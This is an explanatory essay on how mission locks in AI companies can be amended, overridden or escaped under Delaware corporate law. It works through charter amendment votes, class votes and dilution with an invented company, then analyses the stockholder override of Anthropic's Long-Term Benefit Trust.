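# How AI Company Mission Locks Can Be Amended, Overridden or Escaped

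## Mission locks in AI companies and the law behind them

A mission lock is any legal provision meant to hold a company to a stated purpose against the later wishes of its owners or managers. In an AI company, that purpose is usually some version of building powerful AI safely and for the benefit of people at large. The idea predates these companies. A working group of a G8 taskforce on social investment looked for ways to "lock in" a profit-making business to a social aim, according to the philanthropy magazine Alliance. Orrick's *Balancing purpose and profit* (2014), a law firm's survey of the G8 countries, found that none of them legally barred such businesses. It also found that non-owners generally cannot sue when a business departs from its aim.

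Founders of AI companies adopt mission locks because they are wary of future investors, whom they need because advanced AI costs far more than any founder has. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing in November 2026 and another $26 billion in a private sale. Investors who contribute that much expect a profit, and they may eventually prefer an early release to another month of safety testing.

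Anthropic has explained its own mission lock in terms of externalities, which are the harms and benefits of a transaction that fall on people outside it. Customers can bargain over price and terms, but people who might be harmed by a badly tested model and never bought anything from its maker have no such leverage. Corporate law doesn't give them power over the company's directors either, because the rights to elect, remove and sue directors belong to stockholders.

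In an interview with Ortutay (2026) for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by the board's advisers that, in Gadinis's view, Twitter's directors would have breached their duties to stockholders by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to own a public forum. A public benefit charter is meant to give directors room to refuse such an offer.

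Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, thinks the fear of stockholder lawsuits is largely overstated. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation can already favour safety if they can plausibly connect it to long-run value, and courts rarely second-guess them. That is probably right, except when the company is being sold. But an investor with enough votes can replace a cautious director instead of suing, and a mission lock that deals only with lawsuits does not limit that power.

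### Who runs a company, and under which documents

Stockholders own a company's shares, and its board of directors oversees the business and chooses the chief executive. Most large US companies are Delaware corporations, wherever their offices are, so Delaware's statute supplies most of the relevant rules. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the company except where the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the company and its stockholders. Some major transactions need the stockholders' consent as well as the board's.

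The charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, is the document that founders file with the state to create the company. It sets the company's purpose, its classes of shares and their voting rights. Bylaws are the company's internal rules, and they may not contradict the charter. Under the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter, stockholders always keep the power to change the bylaws without the board's agreement, so a mission clause that appears only in the bylaws is weak.

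A company can issue several classes of shares, each with its own rights to vote, receive money or elect particular directors. A holder's voting power, meaning their share of all votes, can therefore differ from their share of the company's value. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its listing, describes a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no economic rights.

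A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and one or more specific public benefits named in its charter. In most other respects, it is an ordinary corporation that can sell shares and pay dividends. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter gives directors wide latitude in striking this balance. Any informed and disinterested decision satisfies the duty unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is supposed to help. The board must report to stockholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but it doesn't have to publish the report unless the charter or bylaws require it.

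### Three forms of lock

The simplest lock is a purpose written into the charter, which Delaware law requires of every public benefit corporation (PBC). Anthropic's charter commits the company to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Such a clause protects directors who want to follow the mission but does little to constrain those who don't. Anthropic has similarly said that its PBC status permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public. A charter can be stricter. The campaign group Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's charter requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, a term that state attorneys general insisted on.

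A company can instead issue a special share to an independent body whose members have no financial stake. This is sometimes a golden share, which has little or no economic value but lets the body veto listed changes, such as a sale or a new purpose. In other cases the share lets the body elect directors, as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does. The body also needs its own legal form. Anthropic's lawyers chose a purpose trust, which serves a purpose rather than named beneficiaries. Because no beneficiary can complain if the trustees neglect their task, the drafter has to give someone else the right to enforce the trust. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, that right belongs to the company and to groups of long-standing stockholders with a large enough stake, who are the parties the trust is supposed to restrain.

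In the third form, a nonprofit controls the company that runs the business. A nonprofit has no owners with a claim to its profits, so on paper nobody at the top gains from abandoning the mission. Control can come from a majority of the votes or from the right to appoint the directors, and a nonprofit can have one without the other. OpenAI is the main example. Its nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls a for-profit PBC, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026). Nonprofit control also gives state attorneys general a role, because they supervise charities and can object when a charity gives up something valuable.

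Companies combine these forms, and the combinations are stronger than a purpose clause alone, but whether they are strong enough is disputed. Weiss argues that formal control isn't the only source of influence, since whoever supplies the money, computing power or know-how can put pressure on the guardians of the mission. Even a public-spirited guardian may give in if the company would otherwise fail. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, have nearly the opposite worry. They accept that guardians may do too little, but think that people who answer to nobody may also do too much and damage both the investors and the mission. A drafter can't fully satisfy both objections, because rules that make guardians harder to remove help them resist the pressure Weiss describes but increase the risk Fried and Reiter describe.

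### Why almost no provision is permanent

These locks are very hard to make unchangeable under Delaware law. The Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* lets a company amend its charter "in any and as many respects as may be desired", so long as the new terms would be lawful in a new charter. The statute expressly allows a company to change its purposes. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 242*, a teaching text, likens the charter to a constitution and adds that it is not a "forever" contract. Founders can write that their mission clause shall never change, but they cannot count on a court to enforce that against their successors.

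A drafter can make consent to a charter amendment harder to get. By default, the board proposes an amendment and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must approve it. The charter may require a supermajority, say 75%, and the company can then lower that threshold only by a vote of the same 75%. The charter may also give one class of shares a separate class vote, which works as a veto. None of these devices prevents an amendment once the people who could block it agree.

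Aguirre, in *Beyond Profit*, sees this as a defect in business law, which she says lacks a durable way for a growing company to bind itself to aims other than profit. The designers of Anthropic's trust were less sure they wanted one. Anthropic called the trust an experiment, observed that people rarely get such a thing right the first time, and let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change it without the trustees' consent. Both positions are reasonable. A lock that nobody can change also preserves its drafting mistakes, and in a field that moves this fast there will be some. But a power to fix mistakes can also be used to remove the lock, and the wording alone rarely distinguishes the two uses. So the practical questions are who must consent to a change, at what threshold, and who can sue to stop it.

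A lock can come undone by six routes:

1. Charter amendment: the board and the stockholders vote to delete or weaken the provisions that make up the lock.
2. Stockholder override: a large enough group of stockholders uses a power in the company's own documents to change or end the lock without the guardians' consent.
3. Loss of public benefit status: the company removes the public benefit provisions from its charter and becomes an ordinary corporation, as Elon Musk's xAI did.
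4. Merger or reincorporation: the company combines with another or moves its legal home, and comes out with a different charter or under a different state's law.
5. Conversion of nonprofit control: the nonprofit exchanges its control for shares, money or narrower rights.
6. Departure of staff and assets: the people, technology and contracts move to a company that has no lock, while the original documents stay exactly as they were.

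### Four questions to put to any lock

For any route, a reader can test a lock by asking who can propose the change, who must agree to it, who must be told and who can go to court.

Tern, an invented company, is a Delaware PBC whose charter names "the safe development of AI" as its public benefit. It has 10 million ordinary shares with one vote each. The founders hold 4.5 million, outside investors 4 million and employees 1.5 million. An independent panel holds one special share, whose only vote is to elect and remove three of the five directors. The charter requires 75% of the ordinary votes for any change to the purpose. The investors, impatient with slow releases, want to replace "the safe development of AI" with "wide access to AI". Tern would still be a PBC with a respectable public benefit, but its directors would have much less reason to delay a product.

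The investors cannot propose this charter amendment themselves, because Delaware law requires the board to propose it first. They need three of the five directors, so even if the two directors the panel did not choose support them, they must win over one of the panel's three. This is Tern's best protection, but it depends on whom the panel chooses.

If the board proposes the change, it needs 7.5 million votes. The founders and the investors together have 8.5 million, so they can pass it even if every employee objects. Either group can also block it alone. The panel has no vote at this stage. Delaware law gives a class of shares its own vote when an amendment would harm the rights of that class or alter its par value or authorized number. Taking away the panel's right to elect directors would harm its rights, so the panel could veto that amendment. Rewriting the company's mission wouldn't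 affect the panel's share in any of these ways. The panel could veto a change to the mission only if the charter said so, and Tern's founders didn't include that provision.

The company must send notice of the meeting to the stockholders entitled to vote, normally with the full amendment or a brief summary of it. The panel is not among them. It will probably hear of the plan from the directors it elected, but Tern's charter doesn't require anyone to tell it. Anthropic's trust, by contrast, holds a special share that carries a right to advance notice of certain key actions, as Morley and colleagues describe. Advance notice alone would not block an amendment, but it would give Tern's panel time to replace a wavering director before the board votes, or to find a lawyer.

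Who can go to court depends on the complaint. If Tern miscounts the votes or skips a class vote that the law requires, a stockholder with a stake in the matter can sue in the Court of Chancery, Delaware's court for company cases. The panel can do so if the complaint concerns its own share. A claim that the directors have neglected the mission is harder to bring. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares, about 200,000 in Tern's case. If Tern were listed on a stock exchange, they would need either 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Because the panel owns only one share, it would need founders, investors or employees to join its suit. A user of Tern's products who owns no stock could not bring this claim. The suit would also have to come before a valid amendment takes effect, because after that the benefit Tern's directors must weigh is wide access.

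## Counting the votes a charter amendment needs

Tern's investors needed the support of three directors and 7.5 million votes to rewrite the company's purpose. Those requirements come from its charter and section 242 of the Delaware General Corporation Law, which governs charter amendments once a company has sold stock. A percentage in a charter can be much harder or easier to reach than it looks, depending on which votes make up the total.

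### From the board's resolution to the filing

The board first adopts a resolution that sets out the amendment and declares it advisable. It then calls a special meeting of stockholders or puts the amendment on the agenda of the next annual meeting. The Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter normally requires 10 to 60 days' notice to stockholders. The amendment needs a majority of the outstanding votes and a majority of any class with its own vote. Once stockholders approve it, the company files a certificate with the state and the new text takes effect.

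If its resolution reserves the power, the Delaware Code also lets the board abandon an amendment at any time before the filing takes effect, even after the stockholders have approved it. In that time, Tern's panel could replace a director who had voted for the change, and the new majority could then abandon it.

Only the board can start this process, so in *Wagner v. BRP Group, Inc.* (2024), Vice Chancellor Laster called the board the "gatekeeper" for charter amendments. BRP, an insurance business, had signed a contract that gave its founder a veto over any amendment as long as he and his allies held at least 10% of the stock. Laster held that this veto violated section 242. He also observed that the people who planned BRP's stock market listing could have put the founder's rights in the charter.

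The legislature has since loosened that rule. Laster (2024) explained in *Salama v. Simon* that a 2024 change to the statute lets a company promise a stockholder by contract that it will get the approval of named people or bodies before acting. A mission's guardians can now hold such a veto, but so can a large investor, and neither veto would appear in the charter. Anyone judging a lock should therefore ask for the company's stockholder agreements too.

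Because the board votes first, a drafter can add a good deal of protection by requiring more directors to agree. The Delaware Code allows this if the requirement is in the charter. Before the company's listing, Anthropic's charter required 75% of the directors to approve changes to its trust provisions, according to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. On Tern's board of five, 75% would mean four directors, so the investors would have to win over two of the three directors chosen by the panel instead of one.

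### Which votes make up the total

In *Salama*, Laster compared three totals against which a company can measure a vote: all the votes that exist, the votes present at the meeting, and the votes cast. Charter amendments normally use the first, so an absent stockholder has the same effect as one who votes no. Opponents therefore don't have to turn up, although they would if only the votes cast counted.

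Dividing a threshold by the turnout gives the share of votes cast that an amendment needs. Suppose holders of 70% of Tern's votes take part, casting 7 million of 10 million votes. Two thirds of all votes is about 6.67 million, or 95% of the votes cast, so opposition from just over 5% of those voting would defeat the amendment. At that turnout, no amendment could meet Tern's own 75% threshold, which requires 7.5 million votes.

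The table shows the share of votes cast that an amendment needs at different turnouts.

| Threshold, as a share of all votes | 70% turnout | 80% turnout | 90% turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over half | 71% | 63% | 56% |
| Two thirds | 95% | 83% | 74% |
| 75% | Impossible | 94% | 83% |
| 85% | Impossible | Impossible | 94% |

Turnout matters little while a few founders and funds hold nearly all the stock, since each of them is easy to contact. It can matter a great deal after the company goes public, when low turnout makes the mission clause harder to weaken but also makes its drafting mistakes just as hard to fix.

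The total is also counted in votes, not shares. Under the Delaware Code, where shares carry more or less than one vote, every proportion of stock in the statute means a proportion of votes. Say Tern raises money by selling 5 million non-voting shares. It now has 15 million shares but still only 10 million votes, so 7.5 million votes are still enough to change the purpose, although they belong to only half the shares. The founders' stake in the company falls from 45% to 30%, but their voting power stays at 45%. For a company that must keep raising money, non-voting shares are an attractive way to do so without weakening a lock, if investors will accept them.

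High-vote shares have the opposite effect on the threshold. If Tern had given its founders ten votes a share from the start, they would hold 45 million of 50.5 million votes, or 89%. They could meet the 75% requirement alone, so the same clause would restrain only the other stockholders.

### Blocs and new shares

A bloc of stockholders who are expected to guard the mission can also become the core of a majority against it. Call the bloc's share of the votes f and the threshold T. If the bloc supports an amendment, its allies still need T − f of all votes, and they must find them among the remaining 1 − f. The fraction of the other stockholders they need is therefore

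(T − f) / (1 − f).

Tern's founders hold 45% of the votes and the threshold is 75%, so an amendment they support needs 30/55, or about 55%, of the other stockholders' votes. That is barely more than an ordinary majority of those votes. If the founders held 60%, the amendment would need only 37.5% of the other votes and could pass with most of the other stockholders against it.

The bloc can veto the amendment if it holds more than 1 − T of the votes. Against an 85% threshold, that means just over 15%, so a holder with 20% can block alone. But that holder's percentage shrinks each time the company sells voting shares to others. If new shares enlarge the total by a third, 20 votes out of 100 become 20 out of 133, which is 15%, and the remaining holders have the 85% they need. In general, a holder with a share h of the votes loses the veto when the total has grown by h/(1 − T) − 1. Tern's founders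 would lose theirs after the company had issued 8 million new one-vote shares, an increase of 80%, which could happen over several large funding rounds.

A company can sell only as many shares as its charter authorizes, so a low authorized number gives the holder some protection. How much protection depends on the vote needed to raise that number. In 2023 Delaware made that vote easier for listed companies, which now need only more votes cast for the increase than against it. Laster calculated that if half the votes are present, the usual minimum for a valid meeting, an increase can pass with 25.1% of all votes. If a company lowers that minimum to one third, as it may, 16.7% is enough. If Tern were listed, it would need 7.5 million votes to change its purpose but perhaps 1.7 million to authorize the shares that would dilute the people defending that purpose.

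Many charters contain a clause that seems to prevent this by requiring a majority of all outstanding votes for a share increase. The charter of Tilray Brands, a cannabis and drinks company, had one, and in *Salama* a stockholder sued to enforce it. Laster found both sides' readings reasonable. After considering evidence outside the statute's text, he decided for the company and concluded that Tilray's older clause only removed a separate class vote. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*, in force since August 2026, settles the point for standard clauses of this kind. A drafter who wants the old, harder vote must now expressly exclude the new rule or require a greater or additional vote.

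### When a class votes separately

Tern's panel could veto an amendment that took away its right to elect directors, but not one that rewrote the mission. The leading authority on this distinction is a 2024 Delaware Supreme Court decision involving Fox, the media company, and Snap, which owns Snapchat.

In 2022 both companies amended their charters to protect their officers from paying damages for careless decisions. Neither put the amendment to a vote of its non-voting Class A stockholders. Those stockholders sued, arguing that stockholders have three basic powers, to vote, to sell and to sue, and that the amendments had taken away part of the power to sue. Section 242 requires a class vote when an amendment harms the "powers, preferences, or special rights" of a class, so they claimed that the amendments had needed a separate Class A vote.

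Chief Justice Seitz (2024) rejected the argument in *In re Fox Corporation/Snap Inc. Section 242 Litigation*. He held that the statute's phrase covers rights that the charter or a statutory default rule attaches to a particular class, but not rights that come with owning any stock, such as the right to sue a careless officer.

The ruling follows two older cases that are more relevant to mission locks than the facts of Fox and Snap are. In *Dickey Clay* (1942), a company increased the number of its class A shares, which ranked ahead of the common stock for dividends. Most of the common stock voted against the amendment, but the court held that its holders had no right to a separate vote because only their relative position had changed. In *Orban* (1993), the Court of Chancery reached the same result when a new issue of preferred stock diluted the common stockholders' voting power. A guardian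 therefore cannot rely on a class vote to stop its votes from being diluted.

The stockholders in the Fox and Snap case had a respectable argument. The trial judge saw a lot of merit in their plain reading of "powers" but felt bound by precedent, which the stockholders never asked the Supreme Court to overrule. A drafter should still treat the narrow reading as settled, because the Supreme Court relied on some eighty years of consistent practice.

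Drafters can solve this by writing the veto into the guardian's own share. If Tern's charter gave the panel's share a vote on any change to the company's purpose, that vote would be a special right of the class. Deleting it would harm the class, so the panel would have to agree to the deletion too. Such a vote is also unusually durable, because the Delaware Code lets a charter take away stockholders' votes on any subject except the class votes in section 242. Selling ordinary shares to other people doesn't dilute the panel's vote either, because its share is the only one in the class.

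### Protecting the amendment clause

If a charter requires 75% of the votes to change the company's purpose and a simple majority to change everything else, section 242 still requires 75% to lower that threshold. Without this rule, 51% of the votes could delete the threshold and then change the purpose.

The rule protects the clause that sets the percentage, but not every provision that affects how hard the percentage is to reach. Suppose Tern's investors and employees, who together hold 55% of the votes, want the new purpose and the founders oppose it. The investors and employees are 20 points short. But if the board cooperates, their 55% is enough to create a new class of stock with ten votes a share, since Tern's charter requires 75% only for changes to the purpose. The board then sells 800,000 of the new shares to the investors. That adds 8 million votes, giving the founders' opponents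 13.5 million out of 18 million, which is exactly 75%. Under *Orban* the founders get no class vote on the new shares. They could sue, and a court might well stop a share issue designed to defeat them, but a line in the charter would have protected them without relying on a judge's sense of fairness.

A consent right held by someone who owns no shares is even less protected from amendment. The Delaware Code lets a charter term depend on outside facts, including a decision by any person or body, so Tern could have required the consent of an independent panel without issuing it any shares. But on the statute's wording, an ordinary majority could probably delete that requirement, because it is neither a larger stockholder vote nor a right of a class.

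It is better to apply the high threshold to the amendment clause, the purpose, and every provision on share classes, voting rights and the election of directors. The clause should also cover additions, because opponents may add a contradictory provision without changing the old text. For example, the charter of National Intergroup, a drug wholesaler, required 80% of the voting power to amend or repeal its article on directors, "or adopt any provisions inconsistent with" it, and applied the same rule to similar provisions in the bylaws.

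An investor group called Centaur tested that wording in 1990. It held 16.5% of the stock and wanted to sell off the company or much of it. It planned to enlarge the board from nine directors to fifteen so that it could fill a majority of the seats at one annual meeting. Centaur argued that the words "similar provision" were ambiguous and that it needed only 50.1% of the votes. Justice Walsh (1990), in *Centaur Partners, IV v. National Intergroup, Inc*, found the wording clear and ruled that Centaur needed 80%.

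He also reasoned that a supermajority clause lets a minority overrule the majority, so its drafters must leave no doubt about what the stockholders intended. If the clause is unclear, majority rule applies. Unclear wording would have lowered National's threshold from 80% to a majority, with nothing in between. *Chancery Interprets Charter and DGCL to Allow Reincorporation in Nevada* (2024) reports that the Court of Chancery repeated the rule in 2024.

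### Signatures in place of a meeting

Unless the charter forbids it, the Delaware Code lets stockholders approve an amendment by signing written consents, without a meeting or advance notice. The signers need as many votes as they would at a meeting where every share was present and voted. They must deliver enough consents within 60 days of delivering the first, and the company must promptly tell the stockholders who did not sign. Snap made its 2022 amendment this way. Its board recommended the change, and the holders of its Class C shares, which carry ten votes each, signed consents.

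Written consent removes the delay without lowering Tern's threshold. The board could adopt its resolution on a Monday. If it set no other date, only stockholders who held shares at the close of business that day could sign. The founders and investors, with 8.5 million votes, could sign on Tuesday, and the company could file the amendment that afternoon. The employees would learn of the new purpose after it had taken effect. Tern's panel might not have time to replace a director or find a lawyer.

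A charter can ban written consent, but a complete ban would also slow the panel down. The panel holds the only share of its class, so written consent lets it remove one of its directors with a single signature. It makes sense to ban written consent for the ordinary shares and allow it for the panel's share.

### Errors to look for in a charter

A reader who has found the purpose clause and the percentage that protects it should go on to check for the following errors.

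- The supermajority is in the wrong document. Zeberkiewicz and Norman (2017), in *Frechter v. Zier*, describe a company whose bylaws required two thirds of the stock to remove a director. The Court of Chancery struck the bylaw down. Some supermajority requirements are valid only in the charter, and a rule on amending the charter belongs there in any case.

- The percentage has no clear total. If Tern had sold its 5 million non-voting shares, "75% of the outstanding shares" could mean 7.5 million votes. It could also mean 11.25 million, which is more votes than exist. A court that found the phrase ambiguous would apply majority rule, and just over 5 million votes would be enough. "75% of the voting power of all outstanding shares entitled to vote" avoids the problem.

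- The guardians elect a fixed number of directors, and the charter does not fix the size of the board. If Tern's panel elects "three directors" and the bylaws set the size of the board, the stockholders can enlarge it to nine by changing the bylaws. The panel keeps its three seats and loses its majority. The charter should give the panel the right to elect a majority of the board, whatever its size.

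- A standard waiver reaches the guardians' own class. Increasing the authorized number of shares in a class normally requires that class's consent, but charters often waive this, and the waiver may cover every class. Tern could then raise the panel's class from one share to three and issue the two new ones to an ally of the investors, who would outvote the panel in choosing its directors.

- The board can create new preferred stock by itself. Many charters let directors issue preferred shares and set their terms in a document called a certificate of designations. As Seitz notes, that document becomes part of the charter once the company files it. If the directors may also set the voting rights, they can create the ten-vote shares in the example above without asking the stockholders at all.

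- A key definition sits in a private contract. If the threshold depends on who counts as a "founder", and only an unpublished agreement defines the word, nobody outside the company can count the votes. The contract's parties may also be able to change the definition more easily than the charter. A Chancery opinion published by the Delaware Courts holds that a charter cannot incorporate a private agreement by reference, so such a term may not even be valid.

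- The company has overlooked a class vote. Troutman Pepper (2023), a law firm, describes a stockholder who warned the board of a listed shell company, shortly before a merger, that two proposed charter amendments did not comply with Delaware law. One of them would have increased the number of Class A shares. A guardian should check each proposed amendment against its own class's rights and not leave that to the company's lawyers.

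- The clause covers amendments but is silent on mergers. A merger can rewrite a charter too, and Delaware courts don't extend a special vote on amendments to a merger unless the charter clearly requires it.

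## Testing the stockholder override of Anthropic's trust before its listing

The lawyers who designed Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) gave a large enough group of stockholders the power to change it without the trustees' consent, a power Tern's investors lacked. For most of the three years before Anthropic's listing, outsiders could not tell how many votes this required or which document granted the power.

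### How the trust began

Anthropic wrote an earlier version of the trust, the "Long-Term Benefit Committee", into its Series A funding documents in 2021, soon after the company was founded. The committee would not elect a director until 2023, and the company used the time before then to look for weaknesses in the design. When its Series C round closed in 2023, Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust holds. At the same time, investors who bought in the Series C and later rounds gained the right to elect one board member.

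Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, though they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. Anthropic expected them to intervene in extreme events rather than ordinary business, for example to make sure that managers check future models for catastrophic risks instead of putting speed to market above everything else.

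The trust's power to elect directors grew in steps, starting with one of five seats. According to Fried and Reiter, a second seat was due in May 2026 or once the company had raised $5 billion, and a third in May 2027 or at $6 billion. Anthropic raised the money so quickly that the trust gained the right to its second seat in July 2024 and its third that November, about two and a half years early. The trust was slower to use these rights. It had planned to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the election of Jay Kreps until May 2024. The board later grew to seven, with four seats for the trust.

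### Three ways to amend it

Morley and colleagues, who were Anthropic's outside counsel on the design, described three ways to make a change that could materially alter the trust or its rights:

1. The trustees and the stockholders agree to it.
2. The trustees and the company's directors agree to it, but only until the trustees can elect a majority of the board.
3. A supermajority of stockholders approves it, with or without the trustees.

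The second path closed in November 2024, which makes sense because from then on the trustees could have been negotiating with directors they had mostly picked themselves. The third path is the override, which Anthropic calls a failsafe and Fried and Reiter call a kill switch. The lawyers wrote that the required supermajority would grow as the company gained experience and its technology became more powerful, but gave no figure.

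They also wrote that the trust agreement, the charter and the other key agreements shared one harmonized set of amendment processes. A reader who found a number in the charter could therefore reasonably take it for the stockholder majority needed for the override.

### The numbers in the charter

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes AI Lab Watch, found the stockholder thresholds in June 2024 by requesting Anthropic's charter from the State of Delaware. To change the provisions on Class T stock, stockholders had to reach a "Transfer Approval Threshold", which they could do in either of two ways. Both became harder in November 2025.

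| Route | Whose votes count | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By group (all three needed) | Founders' voting common stock | Majority | 75% |
| | Series A preferred stock | Majority | 50% |
| | Other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75% |
| Pooled | All stock with general votes | 75% | 85% |

The percentages apply to all outstanding shares of each kind. Non-voting preferred stock and the trust's own shares don't count at all.

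The group route can require far fewer votes than the pooled one. Suppose that out of 100 votes the founders held 20, Series A investors 15, other preferred investors 45, and employees and other common stockholders 20. Before November 2025, the group route required bare majorities of the first three groups, which came to just over 40 votes, and the last group had no say. Afterwards it required about 56 votes. The pooled route required 75 votes before November 2025 and 85 afterwards. Few people would call 40 votes out of 100 a supermajority, although founders and both sets of investors would all have had to consent.

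Anthropic had said that the required supermajorities would increase as the trust's power phased in. Under the charter, they increased only once, a year after the phase-in was complete, so for that year the trust had its full power to elect directors while the lower thresholds still applied.

The founders mattered most on either route. If seven founders held equal amounts of voting common stock, four of them could have satisfied the founders' part of the group route before November 2025. After that, it would have taken six, so any two could have blocked it. The charter left the definition of "Founders" to an unpublished voting agreement, one of the drafting errors described above, so outsiders could not check whether a founder who had left the company still counted.

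On the pooled route, the founders could block together if they held more than 25% of the votes, and later more than 15%. Fried and Reiter cite a press estimate from February 2026 that each of the seven founders owned a little under 2% of the company by value, or about 13% between them. Their share of the votes would have been larger because some investors' stock was non-voting. If each voting share carried one vote and non-voting stock made up more than about 14% of the company, the founders would have held more than 15% of the votes, enough to block any pooled vote by themselves under the later threshold.

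Stein-Perlman at first worried that a few big investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might easily reach the supermajority. The exclusion of non-voting stock makes that less likely. Anthropic's listing papers of October 2026 describe the holders of its non-voting stock as primarily strategic business partners, and an exhibit caps Amazon's stake at 12% (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Neither fact shows who held which shares in 2024.

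As at Tern, leaving out the non-voting stock also lets holders of a smaller part of the company reach the threshold. At Anthropic, founders and employees probably held a larger share of the voting stock than of all the stock. Leaving out the non-voting stock therefore protects the trust against outside investors, but much less against the company's own leadership.

An investor could also try to build up a voting stake. The charter entitled the trust to five days' notice before the company sold or transferred stock carrying at least half of all votes. Stein-Perlman would have preferred a 2% threshold, though he said he didn't know how much this would burden the company.

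### How many directors could block a change

A change to the Class T provisions also needed a 75% vote of the board. That meant four votes on a five-seat board and six on a seven-seat board, so two directors could block a change in either case.

The trust could therefore elect enough directors to block an amendment once it had its second seat, four months before it could elect a majority. On the board of five, supporters of an amendment needed two of the trust's three directors even if they had both of the others. On the board of seven, they needed three of the trust's four even if they had all three of the others. The trust could apparently remove its own directors at any time, with or without cause, so it might have replaced one who was about to support an amendment.

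This protection depended on the trust filling its seats. Kreps resigned in May 2026, and *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that the trust had still not replaced him in October. The trust had chosen only three of the six remaining directors, and the chief executive could break a tie. If the 75% rule still applied, a decision needed five votes if only serving directors counted, so two directors could block it, or six votes if all seven seats counted, so one could.

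It also depended on who the directors were. Fried and Reiter list Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, among the four directors the trust had appointed as of April 2026. But loops lists her as chosen by the common stockholders, and infers by elimination that the trust appointed Chris Liddell. Either the seats changed hands or one of the lists is wrong. The difference matters because a senior executive with billions of dollars in company stock is a less independent guardian than an outsider.

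The trust's directors could block decisions more easily than they could pass them. For matters listed in an unpublished investors' agreement, the charter could require approval from either the director elected by preferred stockholders or 61% of the board. The trust's directors could not reach 61% on their own, whether they held three of five seats (60%) or four of seven (57%). The rule was no longer in the charter by October 2026, but loops thought the investors' agreement probably still gave the preferred stockholders' director some powers.

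The high thresholds did not cover everything either. Stein-Perlman's summary lists the article on Class T stock and the amendment article itself as covered, but not the article that states Anthropic's public benefit. The charter may therefore have protected the mission's guardians better than the mission, much as Tern's does. Fried and Reiter are inconsistent about whether the trust could veto a change of public benefit. Their comparison table says it could, but their text describes only a right to notice of certain major transactions, which do not include such a change.

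### Which document held the override

None of these rules let stockholders act alone, because an amendment had to start with the board. This one needed approval from 75% of the directors, most of whom the trust could elect. Like Tern's panel, the trust would also have had a class vote on losing its right to elect directors. Read this way, the Transfer Approval Threshold was required in addition to the trustees' consent, not instead of it.

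Stein-Perlman noticed part of the problem. He wrote that if Anthropic's account of its failsafe referred to these thresholds, it was "odd and misleading", but that perhaps it referred to the trust agreement. He also found provisions that seemed to preserve the Class T stock until the trust chose to convert it, and to bar the company from disempowering the trust before then. These protections looked so strong to him that he doubted he had understood them.

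Anthropic amended the charter again in September 2026, and loops reached a firmer conclusion about the new version. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes, and no clause allowed other stockholders to overrule the trust, so any override had to be in the trust agreement. Fried and Reiter's paper also suggests this. They had reviewed Anthropic's charters from 2021 onwards and still described the supermajority for the kill switch as "unspecified", which would be strange if they thought the charter contained it.

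This reading is probably right for the earlier charter too. Anthropic could have written a clause that converted the trust's stock whenever enough stockholders voted for it, but none of these readers reported one.

The location matters because a trust agreement is a contract outside section 242. If it allowed 85% of the votes to replace the trustees, the stockholders would need no board resolution or class vote. The new trustees would hold the same Class T share and could use it to remove the trust's directors. The charter would not change, so the two directors who could block an amendment would have nothing to vote on. The lawyers' remark about harmonized processes suggests that the trust agreement used the same 75% and 85% thresholds, but it doesn't show whether the 75% board vote also applied there.

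The unpublished voting agreement might also have bound the trust to choose directors in a particular way, since loops inferred from the charter that the trust was a party to it. On 22 October 2026, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), Bilanz's German reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. Four days later, Anthropic filed its listing papers and published the trust agreement with them.

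### Who can enforce a purpose trust

Stein-Perlman's other suspicion was about who has the right to enforce the trust. The company does, and so do groups of long-standing stockholders with a large enough stake. Morley and colleagues did not say how large the stake must be or how long the stockholders must have held their shares.

Stein-Perlman thought the enforcement clause sounded like a straightforward way for the company or its stockholders to subvert the trust. But a right to enforce a trust lets someone ask a court to hold the trustees to its existing terms, whereas a right to amend it lets someone change those terms without a court or a complaint. Stein-Perlman later reported that an outside adviser had called the clause normal for Delaware and relevant only if the trust broke its own rules. He hadn't verified this and remained somewhat suspicious.

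The adviser's view is persuasive, but the threat of a lawsuit might still make the trustees cautious. The trust's purpose mirrors the company's, so the trustees must see that Anthropic balances its mission with stockholders' financial interests and the interests of other people it affects. If the trustees replaced a director who wanted to release a model quickly, a group of investors could sue and argue that the trustees had ignored stockholders' financial interests. The investors would probably lose if the trustees had considered those interests and could explain their choice, since the purpose includes all three interests and sets no weights. The trustees would still have to defend the suit.

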